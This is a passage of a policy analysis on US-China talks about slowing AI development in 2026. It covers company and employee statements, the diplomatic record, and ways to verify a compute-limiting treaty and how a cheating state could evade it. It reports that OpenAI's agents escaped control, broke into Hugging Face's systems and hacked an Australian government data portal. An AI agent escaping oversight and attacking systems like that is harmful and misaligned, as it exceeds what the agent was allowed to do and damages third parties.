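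Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI's endorsement is more tentative than Pachocki's essay. In it, the company allows that "at some point in the future" AI development may accelerate so much that the world has to pace it. Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording. That makes the company's endorsement less surprising and weakens the impression that employees pushed it into endorsing the letter.

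Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the letter is too soft, because readers may take "emerging risks" to mean escaped hacking agents while signatories may mean the end of humanity. thezvi agrees that the wording is ambiguous on purpose, but defends it because it allowed more people to sign. Given this ambiguity, we can't tell from a signature alone whether someone thinks survival is at stake, let alone whether they think it depends on talks with China.

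### What the signatories say for themselves

Seventy people added public comments, which are more informative. At least three mention China by name, according to akrolsmir's copy, and each has a different view of it:

- Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thinks coordination becomes possible once people "in China & the US" can see that the others also want to slow down.
- Michael Thiessen, also at Google, says China has shown a desire to collaborate on safety and that Americans should work with it.
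- Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, expects coordination between American companies to be feasible and considers an arms race with China much the larger threat.

Klingner's comment describes the case in which each government would hold back if it expected the other to. Zhao is less hopeful. He compares the situation to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists considered the possibility that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere and went ahead. He fears that the race will lead governments to take similar risks.

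Leo Gao of OpenAI comes closest to saying that talks with China are necessary for survival. He writes that no actor is willing to stop alone: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." He doesn't mention China, but it is hard to see how the race could slow down if China, one of the two leading countries, kept going. His colleague David Clyde says he is "quite afraid" of every path he can see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, says the world may urgently want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

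Other signatories want the option but hope not to use it. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not believe the current pace is dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks a badly designed attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because he wants someone to plan it properly. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wants the United States to keep its edge and to avoid slowing down while competitors advance. He thinks an agreement would have to be enforceable and prevent countries outside it from gaining an advantage. His views are very similar to those in the China passages of Amodei's essay.

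A company can endorse the letter without changing what it does, because the letter's demand is addressed to the government. In July, around the time Anthropic supported an international effort, it was also asking for tighter export controls and, as Willison notes, a crackdown on distillation. OpenAI still directs its research towards recursive self-improvement. Some employees want more from their employers. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like companies to design ways of coordinating before the government gets involved. Swante Scholz worries that Google, where he works, is contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely.

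But the companies have done more than sign statements. OpenAI's pause in training and the outside evaluators that Amodei promised in September both require some sacrifice. The companies could also start these measures without permission from Washington or Beijing, an advantage over anything the letter asks for.

### In New York and Washington

On 23 September, the day before Trump and Xi met in Washington, Altman and Amodei spoke to the UN Security Council. Altman told its members, who include the United States and China, that countries that compete and "don't always like each other very much" had sometimes come together when faced with a powerful new technology. He said this had to be one of those times, Arab News reports. He also warned, "We could lose control of the future to AI", according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). But he cautioned against "doomerism" and said OpenAI would seek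 a middle path.

Amodei was more specific. He wanted countries to ban the use of AI to make biological weapons, adopt common standards for testing models, improve their means of verification and report serious incidents to one another, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). This list does not include the speed limit from his September essay. Each measure could help countries prepare for a limit, but countries could adopt them all and keep racing.

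He did say that no leader, company or nation "can manage this alone", which is the closest he came in New York to calling cooperation necessary. But he was talking about managing the risks in general, and in the same speech he promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as needed to make each release safe. If Anthropic can do this by itself, cooperation is necessary mainly because of what other developers might release.

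Yoshua Bengio, who also addressed the council, told governments not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, he said "the race is not a law of nature" but the result of the companies' own choices. Pachocki's hope for voluntary slowdowns suggests that he partly agrees. Still, a company that slows down may find that its competitors have not. Bengio wants binding international rules, so he objects more to the companies' excuse for waiting than to the need for an agreement.

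Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said his company had used a Chinese AI model to respond to the attack by OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to Mint. An American company had lost control of its agents, and a Chinese model helped one of their victims defend itself, although Americans usually describe China as the danger. This is only one case, but it shows that stopping Chinese models would also reduce safety in some ways.

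On 24 September Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House dinner for the two presidents, Hürriyet Daily News reports. The dinner gave them access to both leaders, but their attendance isn't evidence that any of them asked for a slowdown. Company leaders' visible role in the summit was making public appeals beforehand. Altman had appealed to the presidents' vanity, and Amodei had suggested the ban on biological weapons as a minimum.

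American companies then signed a voluntary accord with Trump on policing themselves. In October Altman called it "much better than nothing" and said more would be needed (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*). He complained that policymakers had not yet felt how fast AI was improving. If he is right, they may be slow to see why a treaty with China would be urgent.

The table covers the statements described above, so "not stated" does not mean that the person disagrees.

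| Speaker | Are talks useful? | Does a slowdown need them? | Does survival need them? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Yes, with China | Implied | Not stated | Shared tests, oversight and no runaway lead |
| Pachocki | Yes, without naming China | Implied for a lasting one; companies can start alone | Not stated | Shared safety standards that somebody enforces |
| Hassabis | Yes, through international bodies | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
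| Musk | Not stated | Not stated, though he backs a slowdown | Not stated | Not stated |
| Huang | Yes, between researchers | Not stated | Not stated | Less hostility towards China |
| Employees' letter | Yes, without naming China | Implied | Not stated | American support; tools before any slowdown |
| Gao, OpenAI | Yes, without naming China | Yes | Yes, if "coordinate" includes China | Not stated |
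| Moore, OpenAI | Yes, without naming China | Yes | Not stated | Enforcement, and the United States keeps its edge |

### Do these calls serve the companies' interests?

Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, calls Amodei's September essay "self-serving editorializing" that appeared just as Chinese models were catching up. He sees it as an attempt to hold on to a vanishing market lead, Forlini reports. Others suspect that the companies want to impress investors, since warning that a product may overpower humanity also implies that it is very powerful. Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, according to Martin.

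The companies would benefit from the crackdowns they propose on distillation and chip smuggling, and from some of their other proposals too. Strict testing rules would take a smaller share of revenue from a large company than from a small one. A treaty that slowed everyone equally would preserve the current ranking, with American companies at the top.

The evidence on investors suggests otherwise. AI shares fell after the September statements, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock offering, as Martin notes. A company that wanted only to raise its valuation would be very unlikely to call for slower progress that week. But neither company was listed, so the fall mostly reflects investors' views of other firms, such as those that sell chips and computing power. OpenAI may also have had other reasons for the delay.

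In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman says that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. An executive with purely commercial motives would say the same, so Altman's actions are better evidence of his motives. OpenAI paused some training after an embarrassing incident. His proposed treaty would also put the company under oversight shared with Beijing, which is an odd request if he wants to keep its secrets from Chinese competitors.

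The commercial explanation therefore works well for the demands on chips and distillation, which companies might make even if they thought AI was perfectly safe. It works less well for the proposals to share testing with China or limit how far ahead the United States may get. It is weaker still for the staff, many of whom presumably own shares in their employers and would lose money in a serious slowdown. The 267 who signed anonymously also seem to have expected some harm from being identified.

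The timing doesn't settle the matter either, because the companies would have spoken up in the summer of 2026 under both explanations. The calls came while Chinese models were improving quickly, but they also followed the attack on Hugging Face and, in September, Coxon's resignation.

Even if the companies' motive were entirely commercial, they could still be right that AI is dangerous and that a slowdown needs China. Nvidia's interest in selling chips doesn't show that Huang was wrong about researchers talking, and the same standard should apply to Amodei and Altman. Motive matters more when outsiders have to take a company's word. Pachocki, for example, strongly expects progress to lead to recursive self-improvement, but he bases this on "internal results" that readers cannot inspect. They have good reason to discount his claim until someone independent has seen those results. In contrast,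 Epoch AI and the British and American testing institutes have measured the size of the American lead without relying on the companies. Bengio's warning about the danger doesn't rely on a company's word either, and he made it in the same speech in which he rejected the companies' excuse for racing.

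## What have the two governments discussed, and how does Beijing read the companies' proposals?

American and Chinese leaders or their delegations have discussed AI on six main occasions since November 2023. They have agreed that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, that each government will warn the other of serious AI incidents, and that officials will keep meeting. Nothing they have published limits how fast either country may develop AI.

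### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of advanced AI. The first talks took place in Geneva six months later. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) gives the Chinese foreign ministry's account of them. The diplomat in charge of relations with North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation. Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, who now works for Anthropic, led the American one.

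Each delegation explained how it saw the risks of AI and what its government was doing about them. This was a very general version of exchanging testing practices, though no tests appear in the ministry's account. The Chinese wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. They also took what the ministry called a firm stance on American "restrictions and suppression", presumably mainly the chip controls. American participants have also said that the Chinese side turned to export controls. The subject was relevant to the American delegation, which included the Commerce Department, the agency that administers the controls.

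There was no second round of talks before Biden left office. But when he and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they agreed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Volny describes in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. This is the clearest rule about AI the two governments have made, but it covers only one use of the technology.

### Trade negotiators take over

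President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, while officials were exploring an emergency channel for AI. The two governments unveiled a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). This framework covered relations in general, and the governments did not agree on the AI channel until September.

The channel came out of an eighth round of trade consultations, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent concentrated on creating the channel. China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion at the consultations the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue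 on AI* (2026). The foreign ministry had described the Geneva meeting in nearly the same way, so Beijing seems to regard the new talks as a fresh start.

The summit seemed at first to have produced little on AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September that it had ended without a formal AI agreement. That night the White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published its own version the next day.

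*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. In the American text, the countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the next exchange would occur "by November 2026". In the Chinese text, they agreed to establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and the next exchange would occur "in November 2026". According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the American side also announced that the presidents had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese text still calls it AI, so the dialogue is about AI in general despite its American name.

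Both texts also provide for an incident channel, but neither defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as one, and who would answer the call.

Chinese commentators had much the same questions. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggests an agenda for the November exchange, partly on the basis of conversations with people connected to the Chinese negotiators. Yuyuan Tantian is a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, so its suggestions may be close to official thinking without binding anyone. It thinks the two countries should:

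- agree on what counts as a major risk, and which behaviour by a model counts as a serious loss of control;
- decide which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what happens if a government fails to report one;
- include AI in wider exchanges, so that China participates fully and other countries have a say.

The second item is the most demanding. A government that had to report every escaped model within a fixed time, and faced a penalty for concealing one, would give up more than the September texts require, though it could still build the next model as fast as it liked.

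Including AI in the trade talks puts it before Bessent and He, who are more senior than the officials who met in Geneva and who meet regularly. But they also negotiate over tariffs, soybeans and rare earths, so a dispute over any of these could interrupt the AI discussions. The current trade truce runs only until January 2027. Trade negotiators are also expected to link issues, so this arrangement could encourage China to connect AI safety with chips, which Americans may dislike.

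### What came of the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, before the two presidents met again at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Bessent set out what Washington wanted. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. His was the first clear American offer to exchange testing practices under the new dialogue. Bessent did not suggest that either country slow down, and he warned against illusions about their differences.

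The incident channel was still not operating just before the summit, according to several people familiar with the discussions cited in To Thema Online's *Συνάντηση Τραμπ*, which draws on Reuters. They did not explain the delay. Without the channel, they said, the two governments relied largely on senior officials contacting each other directly. Washington would have had to use those contacts to explain what had happened if another swarm of agents had escaped in October and broken into a Chinese network.

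When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese summary of the meeting also included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the relationship. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted that the American government had not yet published its own summary.

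The Americans announced two further results orally. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions". This would be another rule about a particular use of AI, much broader than the one from Lima. But no written statement released after the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese summary does not mention military systems.

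The rule's requirements are also unclear. Volny asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. The difference could be large in practice, because a human who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute is only formally involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries. He expects commanders under pressure to rely on the AI's recommendations if there are no clear limits.

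On the same day as Bessent's interview, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he didn't say what they would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. He may have meant the understanding on military decisions, the exchange of testing practices or something new. The guardrails can't be counted as a limit until someone writes them down.

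### Did the November exchange take place?

The evidence shows only that the two governments planned the dialogue. According to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, and the ministry told the reporter to ask the responsible department. That department is probably the commerce ministry, which announced the September discussion.

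The governments had also planned to discuss AI in Shenzhen, alongside the summit, and Bessent might count that as the exchange. Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, apparently did not, since its article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, five days after the presidents met, still describes the next dialogue as set for November.

*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reports that both sides had formally confirmed a meeting for 27 November and that officials were preparing the agenda and choosing participants. No other outlet seems to have reported this date, and there appears to be no public account of the meeting. It may have happened quietly, or the governments may have postponed it past November, the first deadline the new dialogue had set for itself.

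### Brakes and guardrails

Trump has consistently refused to slow down. At the end of the September summit he told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, though the best measurements suggest six or seven months. He did not want to share much with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

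VOA reports that at the APEC summit Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements" that people have to watch. The next day he announced the joint guardrails and said of superintelligence (SI) that "it may be too super", according to WGCU. This was milder than his earlier claim that fears about AI were a hoax. But in the same press conference he promised to keep pushing for American data centres and said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). His tone has therefore changed on safeguards, but he still wants to win the race.

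Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks, The Straits Times reports. This somewhat supports Anthropic's belief that talks go best when the lead is large. But Trump also gives the lead as his reason for not opening up to China, so a larger lead might make him more willing to meet Xi but less willing to make concessions. Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

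The American government has guardrails of a sort at home. On 3 December, officials met six companies that had signed the voluntary accord on policing themselves. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment and stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. A joint version with Chinese companies would address the kind of accident that happened at Hugging Face. It would slow development only if companies had to wait until they passed an audit, which the accord doesn't appear to require.

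Some members of Congress want much more. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says this "can't wait until 2027", according to VOA. So far, American officials have not adopted any of this as their position in meetings with China.

### Did Beijing use the talks to get chips?

One fear about talks is that Beijing would demand chips in return for an agreement. The closest example in the official record is the Geneva meeting on AI safety, where Chinese officials complained about the chip controls and linked them to safety. By the foreign ministry's account, they also discussed risks and governance. Nothing in that account suggests that they offered to make AI safer in exchange for chips, or that they refused to discuss safety until they got some.

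China didn't get any relief from US chip controls, either. The Biden administration tightened them again about two weeks after the Lima meeting, and they were still in force when China agreed to the incident channel in 2026. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to advanced chips and servers, and new American chip restrictions took effect the day Trump and Xi met. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Beijing still promised more cooperation on AI.

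Beijing has complained about the controls without making their removal a condition of modest agreements. This is only mildly reassuring, because China gives up very little in those agreements. It would give up a great deal by accepting a limit on development, and it might demand correspondingly more in return.

Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, counts an easing of the technology embargo among China's gains, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*. For example, Chinese companies can now buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence. But it is hard to attribute this to talks about AI safety, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Nvidia's Jensen Huang already favoured selling chips to China. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own chips, so it seems less likely that Beijing entered the talks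 to obtain the H200.

Beijing could also benefit from delay. Kuo Yu-jen, who directs a research institute at Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University, thinks Xi's goal at the summits was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Delay would help China catch up if the United States held something back during the talks. The United States is holding back very little now, since American companies can develop AI at full speed and the chip controls are getting stricter. Kuo's point would matter more if Washington paused first and then negotiated, as Lifland recommends.

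The export controls may explain some of Xi's warmth. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says China needs to "stop this spiral of additional export controls" and sees Trump as Xi's best hope of doing that, The Straits Times reports. That is a reason to seek good relations in general, and AI safety is one of several subjects on which China can be agreeable without giving up much.

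### How Beijing reads the companies' plans

Beijing responded to Amodei's September essay with hostility, calling the plan a Cold War script, according to The Next Web. The reaction is understandable, since the essay asks for China's cooperation on pacing and also for stricter controls on China's chips. Two months later, the United States restricted remote access to chips, as Amodei had wanted. There is no evidence that his essay led to the rules, but a Chinese official could easily see a safety-focused company and the American government wanting the same thing.

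Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, suspects that Washington wants the two countries to manage risks together while the United States keeps its technological advantage, according to Global Times. Amodei recommends roughly this approach. Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, may not dispute Cui's description, since his department helped draft the latest chip restrictions.

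Jake Sullivan has said that Chinese officials see American proposals to restrict a capability as a trap. The Geneva meeting helps explain why. The American government talked to them there about the dangers of advanced AI only seven months after it had tightened its chip controls.

Beijing also objects to any coalition of democracies, such as the one Amodei proposed in June. In mid-November, journalists asked the foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called AI the common wealth of humanity and said nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026).

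China's alternative is the UN, along with a World AI Cooperation Organization that it proposed in 2025 and wants to base in Shanghai. China and developing countries would have more influence in these bodies than in the American-led one OpenAI suggested, which may therefore have little appeal in Beijing. Altman's later idea of joint oversight is much closer to something Chinese officials could accept.

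Anthropic fears that China would use a slowdown to catch up, while Beijing fears that America would use one to stay ahead. Neither fear has much to do with whether superintelligence is dangerous, so a Chinese official could fully accept Hubinger's warning and still think that Amodei's terms were designed to keep China behind.

### Does China share the fear?

Some prominent Chinese scientists have publicly warned about the dangers of AI. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. The authorities do not seem to have punished them for this, but scientists do not decide how fast China builds AI.

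Xi's words in Shenzhen matter more but are harder to interpret. Keeping AI "under human control" could mean preventing a superintelligence from escaping. It could also mean keeping humans in charge of weapons, or making sure chatbots say what the Communist Party wants. The Chinese government could sincerely want all three while worrying much more about the last two.

Yuyuan Tantian's agenda is more specific. It covers models that go out of control or escape, and calls for both governments to be told of such events immediately. This is closer to what frightens American safety researchers than anything in the September texts. Yuyuan Tantian also seems eager for cooperation. It interviewed a former OpenAI engineer and Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who said his state could begin building trust with China if the federal government moved slowly. But the agenda treats escaped models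 as incidents to report and learn from, which would not reassure people who think the first escape of a superintelligence would leave no chance to prevent another.

Chan argues that Chinese policymakers think runaway AI is still far off. That would explain why they endorse human control of AI while promoting its use throughout the economy. It also fits Kwan Yee Ng's doubts about proposing a coordinated slowdown to China, and Anthropic's finding that few leading Chinese developers publish safety results. A government that expected disaster within a few years would probably demand more testing. The same could be said of the United States, where the controls that companies promised Trump are still voluntary.

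The two governments agree more about dangers that are already visible. According to The Straits Times, they share an interest in preventing attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons and agents that nobody can control. The newspaper also reports that OpenAI's agents had hacked into an Australian government data portal. Either government could want a telephone call after such an incident, even if it didn't believe in superintelligence. Gilad Abiri, writing for Caixin, thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. This is close to Bessent's wish to exchange practices for testing models, so testing may be the most ambitious subject on which the two sides could make progress.

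If Chan is right about China, and Trump means what he says about winning, both governments resemble the confident government in the earlier game. It would slow down only under an enforceable limit or if it changed its mind about the danger. Exchanging test results is the item on the current agenda most likely to change anyone's mind. A Chinese official who doubts American essays might believe an experiment that Chinese researchers could repeat on a Chinese model.

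## Could an agreement be checked well enough to answer the fear of cheating?

People who want a treaty and people who fear one both need to know how soon each country could catch the other cheating. Suppose China signed a limit on AI development and secretly broke it. If the Americans found out after two months, they could resume work with most of their lead intact, and China would have gained little. If they found out after a year, the lead might be gone. China would have the same worry about American companies, which have far more chips and could pull away quickly.

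### How early is early enough?

Inspections can deter cheating without catching every case. In the earlier game with risks of 5% and 8%, a country that cheats on a compliant partner expects to gain 5 if the partner doesn't find out in time. If the partner does find out in time and resumes work, both race and each expects −7.2. Keeping the agreement is worth 0, so cheating has no expected advantage once the partner has about a 41% chance of finding out in time (5 ÷ 12.2).

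The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gets 32% with different payoffs, but he mainly examines how quickly inspectors must find a violation for it to count as "in time". In his example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project would go faster the later it started. One started a year into the pause would need 8.6 months to catch up, and one started after two years would need 5.7. Inspectors who need ten months to find a violation would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

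Finding violations sooner costs more, and eventually monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries. In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to about 32 months, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the two countries pause for five years. Gan chose his payoffs and costs for illustration, so the exact durations mean little, but a pause plausibly gets harder to police as computing power grows. Limiting new chips would presumably help.

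In Gan's example, when monitoring is just good enough to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that mainly fears losing its lead might accept this, because a rival that weighs the odds won't try. Someone who thinks one secret superintelligence would kill everyone would find it much less reassuring. By Gan's formula, cutting the chance of success to 5% would take about eight times as much monitoring, more than either country in his example would pay for. Less monitoring would be needed if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no government that understood the danger would want to cheat.

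### An illustrative training run

Suppose a country secretly trains a model with 10^26 operations, 100 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the training takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, those chips would draw about 45 megawatts.

Satellites would probably detect a site of that size if nobody had tried to hide it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, mainly because of cooling. A 10 MW cluster fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers normally found on much larger buildings. A 1 MW cluster can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW cluster fits into a 12-metre container. The 10 MW figure rests on a single study, in which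 an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it.

Electricity records could also reveal the site, since a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But foreign inspectors would need the utility's cooperation, and cryptocurrency mines and some factories draw power just as steadily.

Deliberate concealment makes an agreement harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 chips, but they cannot rule it out. Intelligence agencies may be able to see more than public researchers can.

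A cheat could stay just under 10 MW by using 7,000 chips and training for nearly 14 months, or could split the training among five sites of 9 MW each. Splitting training across sites has worked poorly so far. The largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) nevertheless assume that it will become practical, so that their proposals would still work if it did.

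Better algorithms are a bigger problem for satellite monitoring. The table uses an estimate, cited by Scher and colleagues, that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year.

| Training run | Operations | Chips for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative run today | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| Same ability a year later | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 | 15 MW |
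| Same ability two years later | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| MIRI's limit | 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 MW |

The run would drop below 10 MW in under 18 months. A run at MIRI's limit is already far too small for satellites to detect, so a treaty with a limit that low depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are.

### Counting the chips and checking their work

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory those processors need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. They propose that governments halt production at any factory inspectors could not track. That condition would be hard for China, which is trying to build its own chip industry.

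Chips that already exist are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has located the buildings that house only 15% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The illustrative run needs only 32,000, so even an inventory that was 99.8% complete could miss enough chips for it.

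Once a country has declared its chips, inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing. They can't do this with a power meter alone. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) considers an inspector who sees only a machine's total power draw, while the operator controls the number formats, clock speeds and idle time that determine how much computation the power produces. An operator could therefore declare an inefficient job, run it more efficiently and use the power saved for secret computation. The inspector also can't confirm from the meter that the declared job ran at all.

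A more ambitious idea is for secure hardware to issue a receipt for every computing job. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a company could show that its receipts add up to the full capacity of its data centres and that no job contributed to a forbidden training run, without revealing what the jobs were. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose devices on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world, which would record a digital fingerprint of all data passing through. An auditor could later demand the original data, have a secure facility examine it, and use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

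Nobody could rely on these systems yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips and proofs of what a company trained, are still in research and development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification, and calls even that optimistic. It thinks an ideal cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, a small sum for governments or AI companies, so money need not be the obstacle.

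Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Amodei's dangerous swarm could arrive much sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) selects measures that could be in place within about a year, but they are meant to catch violations of export controls, so they would not cover chips that China makes for itself.

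### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that governments don't have to wait for new hardware to check an agreement. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around the data centres, question employees, and read the companies' messages, code and records of computer use, but they could not change anything. Many companies already keep detailed logs of experiments, so much of the work would be giving inspectors permission to read them.

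Inspectors inside AI companies would resemble the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has begun to host, except that they would answer to a rival government. They could enforce rules that can't be checked with satellites or power meters, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work unsupervised. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also think physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. But inspectors inside DeepSeek might not learn about a military project in another city.

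Someone who works on the secret project might reveal it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work are the closest to ready, because they need little new technology. But these methods work less well when few people know the secret or those people are loyal. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests rewards like those of the American securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers' families. That would matter a lot in China, where revealing a state secret to foreigners would be extremely risky.

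Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. A secret project would have to recruit from this group. Intelligence agencies might notice if some of the best-known people in it stopped publishing or changed jobs, though a small team would be harder to spot.

A treaty can also give its members the right to inspect a suspicious site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this, and the country being inspected may not refuse. But Scher notes that no member has ever used this right. A government that suspects a violation may not want to reveal how it came to suspect the site, or to start a diplomatic crisis over an inspection that could find nothing.

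### What would escape

Inspectors who found every large training run would still miss some kinds of progress, because much of the research on better algorithms needs very little equipment. According to a study Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to learn which of its ideas work at a larger scale.

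Criminal penalties might discourage most of this research even if inspectors couldn't see it. Scher guesses that they would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, the threefold saving that now takes a year would take at least ten years. But a government's own laws would not deter it from running a secret programme.

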